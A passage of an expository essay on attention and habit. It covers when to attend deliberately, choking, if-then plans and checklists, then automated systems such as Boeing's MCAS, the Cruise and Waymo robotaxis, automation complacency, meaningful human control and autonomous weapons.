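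Patients with frontal lobe damage provide further evidence. In one test, they sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then have to switch to another. Many keep using the old rule even after the experimenter tells them it is wrong. Such patients are also easily distracted, which looks like the opposite problem. Norman and Shallice attribute both problems to a damaged supervisory system. Without its normal control, a schema that is much stronger than the rest keeps directing behaviour, and when several are about equally strong, small changes in the surroundings determine which one takes over.

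The theory has limits as an explanation. Norman and Shallice designed it partly to fit people's reports of their own experience, and they acknowledged that many experiments on attention did not test it directly. Cooper and Shallice later built a computer model of the lower level in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, but the supervisor is harder to specify. The original theory does not explain how the supervisor detects that a familiar situation has become one of the five kinds.

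Deliberate control also has drawbacks. It is slow and handles one thing at a time, so a person who attends to each step of a practised action performs it less smoothly. She also responds less to small cues in her surroundings, because deliberate control outweighs their influence on her actions.

### A rule for when to attend

The list does not tell an agent whether a particular case is worth the effort. Driving is always somewhat dangerous, for example, but most people can safely drive to work while thinking about something else. To compare cases, she needs five quantities:

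- p, the chance that the routine misfires here
- H, the harm if it does
- r, the chance that attention catches the error in time
- c, the cost of attending
- q, the chance that attention itself causes an error

If she lets the routine run, her expected loss is p·H. If she attends, she still fails to catch some misfires, which cost her p·(1 − r)·H on average. She also pays c for the effort and q·H for the errors that attention causes. Attending is better when this second total is smaller than the first, which is true when

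p·H·r > c + q·H

The left side is the harm that attention prevents, and the right side is what attention costs.

This rule is a simplification in the spirit of *expected value of control* theory, which Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed as an account of how the brain allocates mental effort. They define the value of a control signal as follows:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

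A control signal has an identity, such as "name the colour, not the word", and an intensity. For each possible signal, the brain adds up the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and subtracts a cost that rises with intensity. It then picks the signal with the highest total. Shenhav and colleagues think that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, makes this choice and that other regions carry it out.

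The simpler rule allows only two intensities, attending and not attending, and assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. It also concerns when people should use control, whereas Shenhav and colleagues describe how people actually allocate it. People can fail to use control when they should because they dislike mental effort. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided demanding tasks even when this meant giving up some reward.

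Recent work extends the theory in ways relevant to the rule. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* adds the person's belief about whether her effort will affect the result, which resembles r. Someone who thinks that checking never catches anything has little reason to check, however serious the errors are. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* suggests that people may keep learning from irrelevant information because the small loss of reward does not justify the effort of suppressing the tendency. This has yet to be tested with larger losses, but it is a reason to be careful about experiments in which a habit costs people only a few pence, because some participants may have reasonably judged that stopping was not worth the effort.

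### The pharmacist

Suppose a pharmacist has filled thousands of prescriptions, and each dispensing error does 1,000 units of harm (H = 1,000). Careful attention catches 80% of errors (r = 0.8) but adds 2 units of effort and delay (c = 2). It also causes an error once in 5,000 prescriptions (q = 0.0002), perhaps because she loses her place while counting.

| Prescription | p | Harm prevented (p·H·r) | Cost of attending (c + q·H) | Better choice |
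|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's usual dose | 0.001 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Let the routine run |
| A changed dose | 0.05 | 40 | 2.2 | Attend |

With these numbers, she should attend whenever the chance of a misfire is above 0.00275, or about 1 in 360. When a dose has changed, the chance is far higher than this because her hand may go to the usual box.

Whether she should attend to the usual dose depends on how harmful an error would be. If the drug were so dangerous that H was 10,000, attention would prevent 8 units of harm for 4 units of effort, so she should attend even to a repeat prescription. Attention becomes worthwhile when H is about 3,300. When H is very large, the effort hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether attention catches more errors than it causes. If q is greater than p·r, she should leave the routine alone however large H is.

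The rule also explains why most of the five situations belong on the list. A new sequence, a fault in progress or a strong competing habit raises p, and danger raises H. Planning is a special case because there may be no routine to fall back on.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio recommended direct control when a script may conflict with our general goals. The rule makes that possibility a matter of degree, but it works only if the agent can estimate the quantities.

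### When the agent can't apply the rule

Of these quantities, the pharmacist is least likely to know p. She attends to a changed dose only if she notices the change, which she may not do when working automatically. Suppose that one prescription in 50 has a changed dose and the rest are repeats. The average chance of a misfire is then about 0.002, so attention would prevent 1.6 units of harm per prescription at a cost of 2.2. If she can't tell which doses have changed, she does better on average to attend to none of the prescriptions, even though attending to the changed ones would be well worth the cost.

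A computer that highlights changed doses would solve this problem. Each time it made her attend to one, it would save about 38 units, an average of 0.76 units per prescription across all 50. The warning is worth having if it costs less than that. It would show her where p is high, which she could not work out from her own record of success, just as the man in the café could not from his.

She may also have too little time. People in the time-pressure experiments needed about half a second to replace a practised response, even though they already knew what had changed. Working through the rule takes much longer, so someone in an emergency has to rely on decisions she made earlier about when to pay attention.

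Even when a pharmacist has decided to attend, her attention may fade. For a changed dose, attending would still be worthwhile if it caught only one error in 20, since it would prevent 2.5 units of harm at a cost of 2.2. But if she stops paying attention, she may believe that r is still 0.8 and rely on a check she is no longer making.

### Choking and the cost of attention

The last difficulty is that attention can damage a skilled performance. A golf experiment in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, by Beilock, Carr and colleagues, suggests how large the effect can be. In it, 21 experienced golfers putted towards a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. After 20 practice putts, each golfer took 20 while listening for a particular tone and 20 while attending to the swing and saying "stop" at the exact moment they finished their follow-through.

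| Condition | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Practice | 15.09 cm |
| Listening for a tone | 13.74 cm |
| Attending to the swing | 19.44 cm |

The golfers putted clearly worse when they attended to the swing than in either of the other conditions. The small improvement with the tones was not statistically significant, and the golfers may have warmed up by then. Golfers who putted less accurately also missed more tones, so the good putters were not ignoring the tones.

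A second experiment compared a strong and a weak skill in the same people. Right-footed footballers dribbled a ball round a slalom course. Experienced players did better with the right foot when they had a distracting task, but better with the left foot when they attended to their feet. Novices did better with either foot when they attended to their feet. So q depends on how well someone has learned the particular movement, and an expert's q can be high for one foot and low for the other.

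Many psychologists think *choking*, a sharp drop in performance under pressure, happens because anxiety makes people monitor movements that they would perform better without monitoring. Rob Gray, who studies baseball batting, says in the ASU News article *To hit or not be hit, that is the question* that experts who consciously attend to their actions in a critical situation interfere with automatic processes.

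If that account were complete, the rule would worryingly imply that experts should avoid thinking about what they are doing exactly when the stakes are high.

Rival *distraction* theories hold that pressure causes worries that leave too little attention for the task. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) trace these theories to research on academic tests. According to *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, researchers have increasingly proposed and studied them over the last decade.

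DeCaro and colleagues found evidence for both explanations by separating two kinds of pressure. Being watched harmed performance on tasks that people do best without much reflection, while high stakes harmed performance on tasks that rely heavily on working memory. *Pressure in the spotlight* points out that real situations often mix the two. A penalty taker in a World Cup final, for instance, has both an audience and a lot to lose.

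### Attending to the aim instead of the movement

In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez replies that the choking experiments show only what happens when people attend to the wrong thing. Bermúdez uses the philosopher David Papineau's distinction between a *basic action*, which a person can simply decide to do, and its components, the smaller movements that practice has made automatic. For a skilled batter, hitting the ball is a basic action, and shifting weight from one foot to the other is a component. Bermúdez argues that performers should focus on the basic action and keep their attention off its components.

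Bermúdez follows Papineau in using separate names for two ways of failing. A player with the *yips* attends to the components of the action, like the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who lost the ability to throw to first base. A player who *chokes*, in this narrower sense, has lost focus on the action itself. Bermúdez compares choking to an everyday slip in which a driver loses track of where he meant to go.

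His main argument is that a person cannot know from training alone which of many practised responses is the right one. When he plays football against his friend Lucho, the situation prompts him to chat, to rest his sore foot, to lie on the warm grass or to punch Lucho for scoring. He has learned to do all of these things, and he thinks he can ignore the irrelevant ones only by keeping the game in mind.

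*Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007) gives this view some experimental support. College players in a batting simulator attended to their hands, the bat, irrelevant tones or the ball as it left the bat. The highly skilled players batted best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat, the result they wanted to control.

Beilock and colleagues' golfers, by contrast, had to monitor a moment after they had hit the ball. Few golfers would choose to attend to that, so the experiment is weak evidence about the kind of attention experts normally use. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, also reject the standard interpretation of such experiments. The philosopher Barbara Montero questions whether the participants were all experts, since some had only two years of serious high-school golf. In her view, real experts have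 practised thoughtfully for about ten years.

However, the golfers are also a problem for Bermúdez. They putted at least as well with the tones as without them, which is surprising if skilled action requires focus on the intended action. He could reply that a tone every two seconds leaves plenty of attention for a short putt on a quiet indoor green, where nothing else prompts a response. He suspects that his argument extends to simpler routines, such as tying one's shoelaces, but doesn't try to show it.

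Schweickle, Appaneal and colleagues (2026) take both theories of choking seriously in *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a position statement for Australian sports scientists. They conclude that keeping attention on the task is critical. They say that athletes who succeed under pressure describe deliberate focus on the task and a strong sense of control. They also report that practising under artificial pressure has a moderate benefit. Learning a skill without step-by-step instructions, for example through an analogy, had a medium effect across ten studies, but most of the participants were novices.

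So q depends partly on what the agent attends to. The pharmacist should think about whether this dose is right for this patient, and count the tablets automatically. Attention to the aim can also reveal a conflict with her goals, because the conflict is seldom in the movement itself.

### Preparing for a conflict before it arises

An agent can attend to her aim before anything goes wrong or only after she notices a problem. The psychologist Todd Braver calls the first *proactive control* and the second *reactive control*. *Proactive control and agency* (Baston, 2022) illustrates them with a driver who wants to buy petrol on the way home. With reactive control, she sees the petrol station, realises she was about to drive past it and changes her plan. With proactive control, she has kept the petrol in mind since leaving work, so she never plans to drive straight home.

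Reactive control takes less effort because she can think about other things until the conflict appears. But she has to notice the conflict, and the woman who moved house passed nothing like a petrol station to remind her of the flat.

Baston thinks that proactive control can work even against influences that the agent never detects. He argues that philosophers such as Levy have focused on reactive control and therefore conclude that we can't control a bias without being aware of its effects. In a 2010 study of hiring, people with implicit prejudices rated applications from Arab-Muslim men below equally good applications from Swedish men, apparently without realising it. An employer who doesn't notice her prejudice can't correct it reactively. But if she keeps the job's requirements in mind as she reads, she will pay more attention to the relevant facts, and the applicant's name may influence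 her less.

As evidence, Baston cites several studies in which people who personally valued being unprejudiced showed less bias than people who mainly wanted to avoid disapproval. These studies compare different kinds of people, so something other than keeping a goal in mind may explain the first group's lower bias. Still, the proposal could help the woman who crosses the road to avoid a stranger, since she could set out intending to walk straight home.

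Baston accepts that proactive control requires an agent to know what she values and which situations are relevant to it. She also has to keep up the effort, which people are not always willing to do. *Expectations don't protect us from emotional distractions* considers the possibility that people don't prepare for rare distractions because preparation so seldom helps. The evidence that rewards make people prepare is mixed. *Reward and Efficacy Modulate the Rate of Anticipatory Pupil Dilation* notes that pupils, which widen with mental effort, often widen before a simple task when people can earn a reward. But recent studies of more complex tasks found little or no sign of this.

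This is a serious weakness because such conflicts are usually rare. A driver who has to keep the flat in mind for half an hour every evening will probably be thinking about something else by the time it matters.

### If-then plans

An agent can avoid this effort with an if-then plan, which links her intention to a cue in advance. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such a plan an *implementation intention*. An example is "if I reach the junction outside the office, I will get into the left-hand lane". She decides once, with full attention, and the cue later reminds her, so the plan acts as a second script that interrupts the first.

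In a 2002 experiment by Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran, 91% of students who wrote down when and where they would exercise during the next week reported exercising, compared with 38% of a control group and 35% of students who had only read about the benefits of exercise. The students reported their own behaviour, so the true difference may be smaller.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which is medium to large. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) reviewed 642 tests and found effects between about 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome.

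Many of these tests involved starting a new behavior, such as exercise, rather than stopping an old one. Breaking a habit is harder because the old response still competes with the new one, and such plans did not work for the smokers in Webb and colleagues' experiments.

Such a plan also requires the agent to foresee the conflict. The Soviet soldiers' commander could have told them, "When you get off the plane, stroll," and the woman who moved house could have planned for the junction. But the pharmacist can't make a separate plan for every possible error, so she needs a more general cue, such as any difference between this prescription and the last.

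### Pointing, calling and checklists

Organisations can design work to require brief attention at the points where an error would matter, so that workers don't have to remember to be careful. Train drivers in Japan, for example, point at each signal and call out what it shows, a practice known as *pointing and calling*. Pointing makes drivers look at the signal, and they have to read it to say the right words.

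In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing and calling with a simple button-pressing task. People made errors on 2.38% of trials when they did neither and on 0.38% when they did both, an 84% reduction for very little effort. But pointing and calling is unusual for people in a short experiment, while a driver may point at the same signal several thousand times in his career.

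Checklists have a similar purpose, and researchers have tested them on a much larger scale. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

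David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found much smaller improvements after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists. They compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

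| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | about 109,000 and 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes could have affected both results. The 2009 hospitals had volunteered, and their staff knew that researchers were measuring the outcome, which may have made them more careful. The Ontario study is better evidence of what happens when a whole health system adopts a checklist. Its result makes a halving of deaths very unlikely in hospitals like Ontario's, but checklists may still help, since the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of death of up to about a fifth.

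One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals already had fewer preventable errors, so p was lower. Another is that some teams completed the checklist without paying attention, so r was lower. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using a hospital's records, because a nurse ticks the same box whether or not anyone has looked at the patient's wristband.

### When the check becomes automatic

Brian Toft and Hugo Mascie-Taylor (2005) described the second problem in *Involuntary Automaticity*, a paper on safety in healthcare. They argued that skilled and conscientious staff who repeat the same check many times may begin to perform it automatically, giving the expected answer without taking in what is in front of them. A check tends to become a habit because it has a regular cue and response and nearly always ends well.

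A second checker helps less when each person relaxes because the other is also checking. If the pharmacist and a colleague each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only half, together they catch 75%, less than the 80% one careful person would catch alone. People who supervise machines face a similar problem.

Rewording the check can make it harder to complete without thinking. If a colleague asks "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?", the pharmacist can say yes automatically, whereas answering "What dose is on the label?" requires reading it. Even an open question can become routine if the answer is nearly always 5 milligrams. It would then make sense to ask it only for prescriptions that the computer has highlighted.

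When a mistake could cause severe harm, a physical barrier may be safer than any check. If the connector on a syringe fits only the right kind of tube, a tired nurse who reaches for the wrong tube can't attach the syringe, and she finds out at once that something is wrong.

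## Automated machines that act against their operators' purposes

A syringe connector that fits only the right tube is safe because its designer foresaw that a nurse might choose the wrong one. Designers of more complicated machines can't foresee every situation, so a machine may carry out its routine when nobody would want it to. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early warning about this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

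Wiener rejected the assumption, held by many people at the time, that a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it and that people could therefore always step in and change what it did. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. The programmers might eventually understand how the machine had chosen its moves, but by then the game could be over. In another of his examples, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

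Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

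The power to stop a machine is also useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he gets no information from them about his position. The woman who drove to her old house had a similar problem, because nothing prompted her to turn round.

The factory owner chose the wrong goal. Engineers can also choose a sensible goal but make the machine act on a signal that is sometimes false, as Boeing's engineers did with the 737 MAX.

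### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some rare flight conditions. Albright (2019), a pilot who wrote a case study of the crash, explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this without certifying a new type of aircraft or retraining pilots. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but five seconds later MCAS would push the nose down again if the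 signal that triggered it was still present.

MCAS responded to a high reading for the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On flight 610 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that maintenance staff had not detected its faulty calibration. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, although the plane was in no danger of stalling.

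According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing also assumed, based on official US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had not examined what would happen if a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the investigators found that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve" the situation.

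The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had done this the day before, when the same plane had the same fault, and they landed safely with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of flight 610 were dealing with several other alerts at once. They also had little time, whereas other people could have intervened much earlier. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that removing any one of them would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

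After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to use the two switches. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots used the switches, but by then the plane was flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

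The Ethiopian crew had been warned about the routine and knew much more about it than the Lion Air crew had, but they still didn't have enough time or strength to correct it. Boeing later changed the routine itself, so that MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent, which concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. The taxi slowed only slightly before it hit her.

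The taxi then stopped, as it should have. But Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, which triggered a script that moves the vehicle out of traffic. The taxi pulled over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), injuring her severely.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. But the script relied on the assumption that nobody was under or against the car. One of the taxi's side cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them. A human driver who had just seen her disappear under the bonnet would almost certainly have known to stay still without a rule.

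The taxi had no driver, and it began to move again too soon for a remote worker to assess the scene and stop it. The engineers were best placed to prevent the harm, because they could have programmed the car to stay put if it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. Cruise made such a change the following month, when it recalled 950 cars. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

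Cruise also made it harder for other people to intervene. Early on, it told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later interviewed 88 staff and contractors and, according to Cruise, did not find that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. Staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and General Motors were clients of the firm, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. This is a reason for caution about the companies' motives, but it doesn't affect the account of what the car did. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident. Regulators can stop a fleet, but like Wiener's patient, they need accurate information to know when they should.

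### Robotaxis in a power cut

A machine can also do harm by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If a car's software is uncertain, the car sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it can go.

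Waymo's cars normally get quick replies to their requests. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed, so some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The script relied on only a few cars needing help at once. Suppose that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if 45 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait nearly four minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote worker.

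Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days, and that the rule had worked well in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Like the woman's old route, the rule came from earlier conditions and worked well until they changed.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is almost certainly the number of stops.

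*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Firefighters at the substation also had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. These firefighters had arrived at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before Waymo says the backlog began, so slow replies can't explain every blocked street.

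Waymo's managers could have suspended the service sooner. Firefighters moved some of the cars, which kept them from their own work. The engineering professor Missy Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote workers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in the cars' requests for help, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes have the same purpose as the computer that highlights a changed dose for the pharmacist.

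### Why human supervisors miss the failure

Each of these systems relied on people to step in when the routine went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this arrangement is weak. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

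People are bad at watching for rare events. In a 1948 study, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge inferred that even a highly motivated operator can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens.

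Taking over is difficult because an operator keeps her skill by using it, and a reliable machine gives her little chance to do so. When the machine does fail, the situation is probably unusual and requires more skill. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training. She also noted that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold a plane level while one engine loses power, so the pilots discover the problem only when the autopilot can no longer compensate.

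People supervise a machine less well when they trust it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do several tasks in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Those who had nothing to do except monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, which suggests that the others missed them because their attention was divided. Staff who are expected to catch 80% of errors because they can spot failures in a test may catch nearer 30% once they trust the system and have other work to do.

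People also follow wrong advice from a machine when they could have judged correctly without it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
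|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of these cases right. A useful system would be wrong much less often than the one in the experiment, but that would also give radiologists more reason to trust each suggestion.

There is some evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the fall.

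Some organisations keep supervisors alert by planting failures for them to find. Airport scanners, for instance, sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag. Staff then see apparent weapons more often, and the organisation can measure how often they notice them.

### Meaningful human control

If people supervise machines this badly, a person's presence doesn't guarantee control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. She helps cause the outcome but lacks the information and options to influence it properly. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons.

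They call the first condition *tracking*. The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. If an officer uses a system to check for children near a target, it should report them if and only if they are there. If their presence gives her a reason to call off the attack, the system must also carry out that decision.

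A good record is not enough to show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no errors, but researchers then found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Their second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

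In both accidents, the automated system failed the tracking condition. Boeing wanted MCAS to push the nose down when the angle of attack was dangerously high and to leave it alone otherwise, but on flight 610 the system pushed the nose down at a normal angle. The Cruise taxi would have pulled over in the same way whether or not a woman was underneath.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS but relied on pilots to handle a malfunction, and the Lion Air pilots, who were responsible for the plane, did not know that MCAS existed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who overestimate what it can do. Read literally, however, the condition requires only one person who could understand both the system and her own responsibility, and Boeing and Cruise may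 each have employed someone like that. That person would not have helped the Lion Air pilots or the woman under the Cruise taxi. The philosophers do say that tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, but their definition doesn't require her to be able to act in time.

Others object that the idea is vague. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* criticizes the use of the term as if its meaning were obvious. Veluwenkamp (2022) finds the tracking condition ambiguous, because a system could respond to the reasons people actually act on or to the reasons they ought to act on. For example, if a taxi company cares more about avoiding bad publicity than about keeping ambulances moving, a car that tracks the company's motives will behave differently from one that tracks what the company should care about.

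Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, and that the answers depend on the setting. This makes the tracking condition much easier to use after an accident, when it is clear which fact the machine missed. But it can still help designers beforehand, because it covers the surroundings as well as the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful human control on a road without cyclists. Similarly, Waymo could have kept its cars under better control by taking them off the streets when the lights failed.

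A system that meets both conditions may still be used unethically. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, therefore calls such control necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

### Autonomous weapons

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio used drones without a stop button as an example of delegation that gives up control. Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

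Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three common objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that robots of the near future will not be able to make the judgements that the laws of war require, such as whether a person is a civilian or whether an attack would do disproportionate harm. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies. The third is that when a robot kills the wrong person, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

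Müller (2016) argues in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that these weapons would probably reduce suffering in war overall. He denies that they take responsibility away from people, and thinks they could even make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. This is plausible insofar as a machine can record its sensor data and orders, but an army may be no more willing to share those records than Cruise was to describe its accident.

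The objection about judgement may weaken as robots improve, but the objection in principle will not. Landmines are a poor precedent for defending autonomous weapons. Armies have long used them, and they also kill without anyone choosing the victim, but most countries have banned anti-personnel mines partly for that reason.

Experts also disagree about when a person has to be involved. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro thinks that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow careful procedures, like NATO's, when they decide where and how to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be direct, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because an official rule that a commander must understand the relevant factors doesn't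 ensure that she does. These include the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians are nearby, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could take it over.

Asaro's requirement has problems too, because a human decision just before an attack adds little if the person making it has been trained to trust the system. In March 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the plane as an incoming missile. The operators had to approve the launch but had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

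Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, a five-day conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will do this work and may recommend whether the rules should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

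Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

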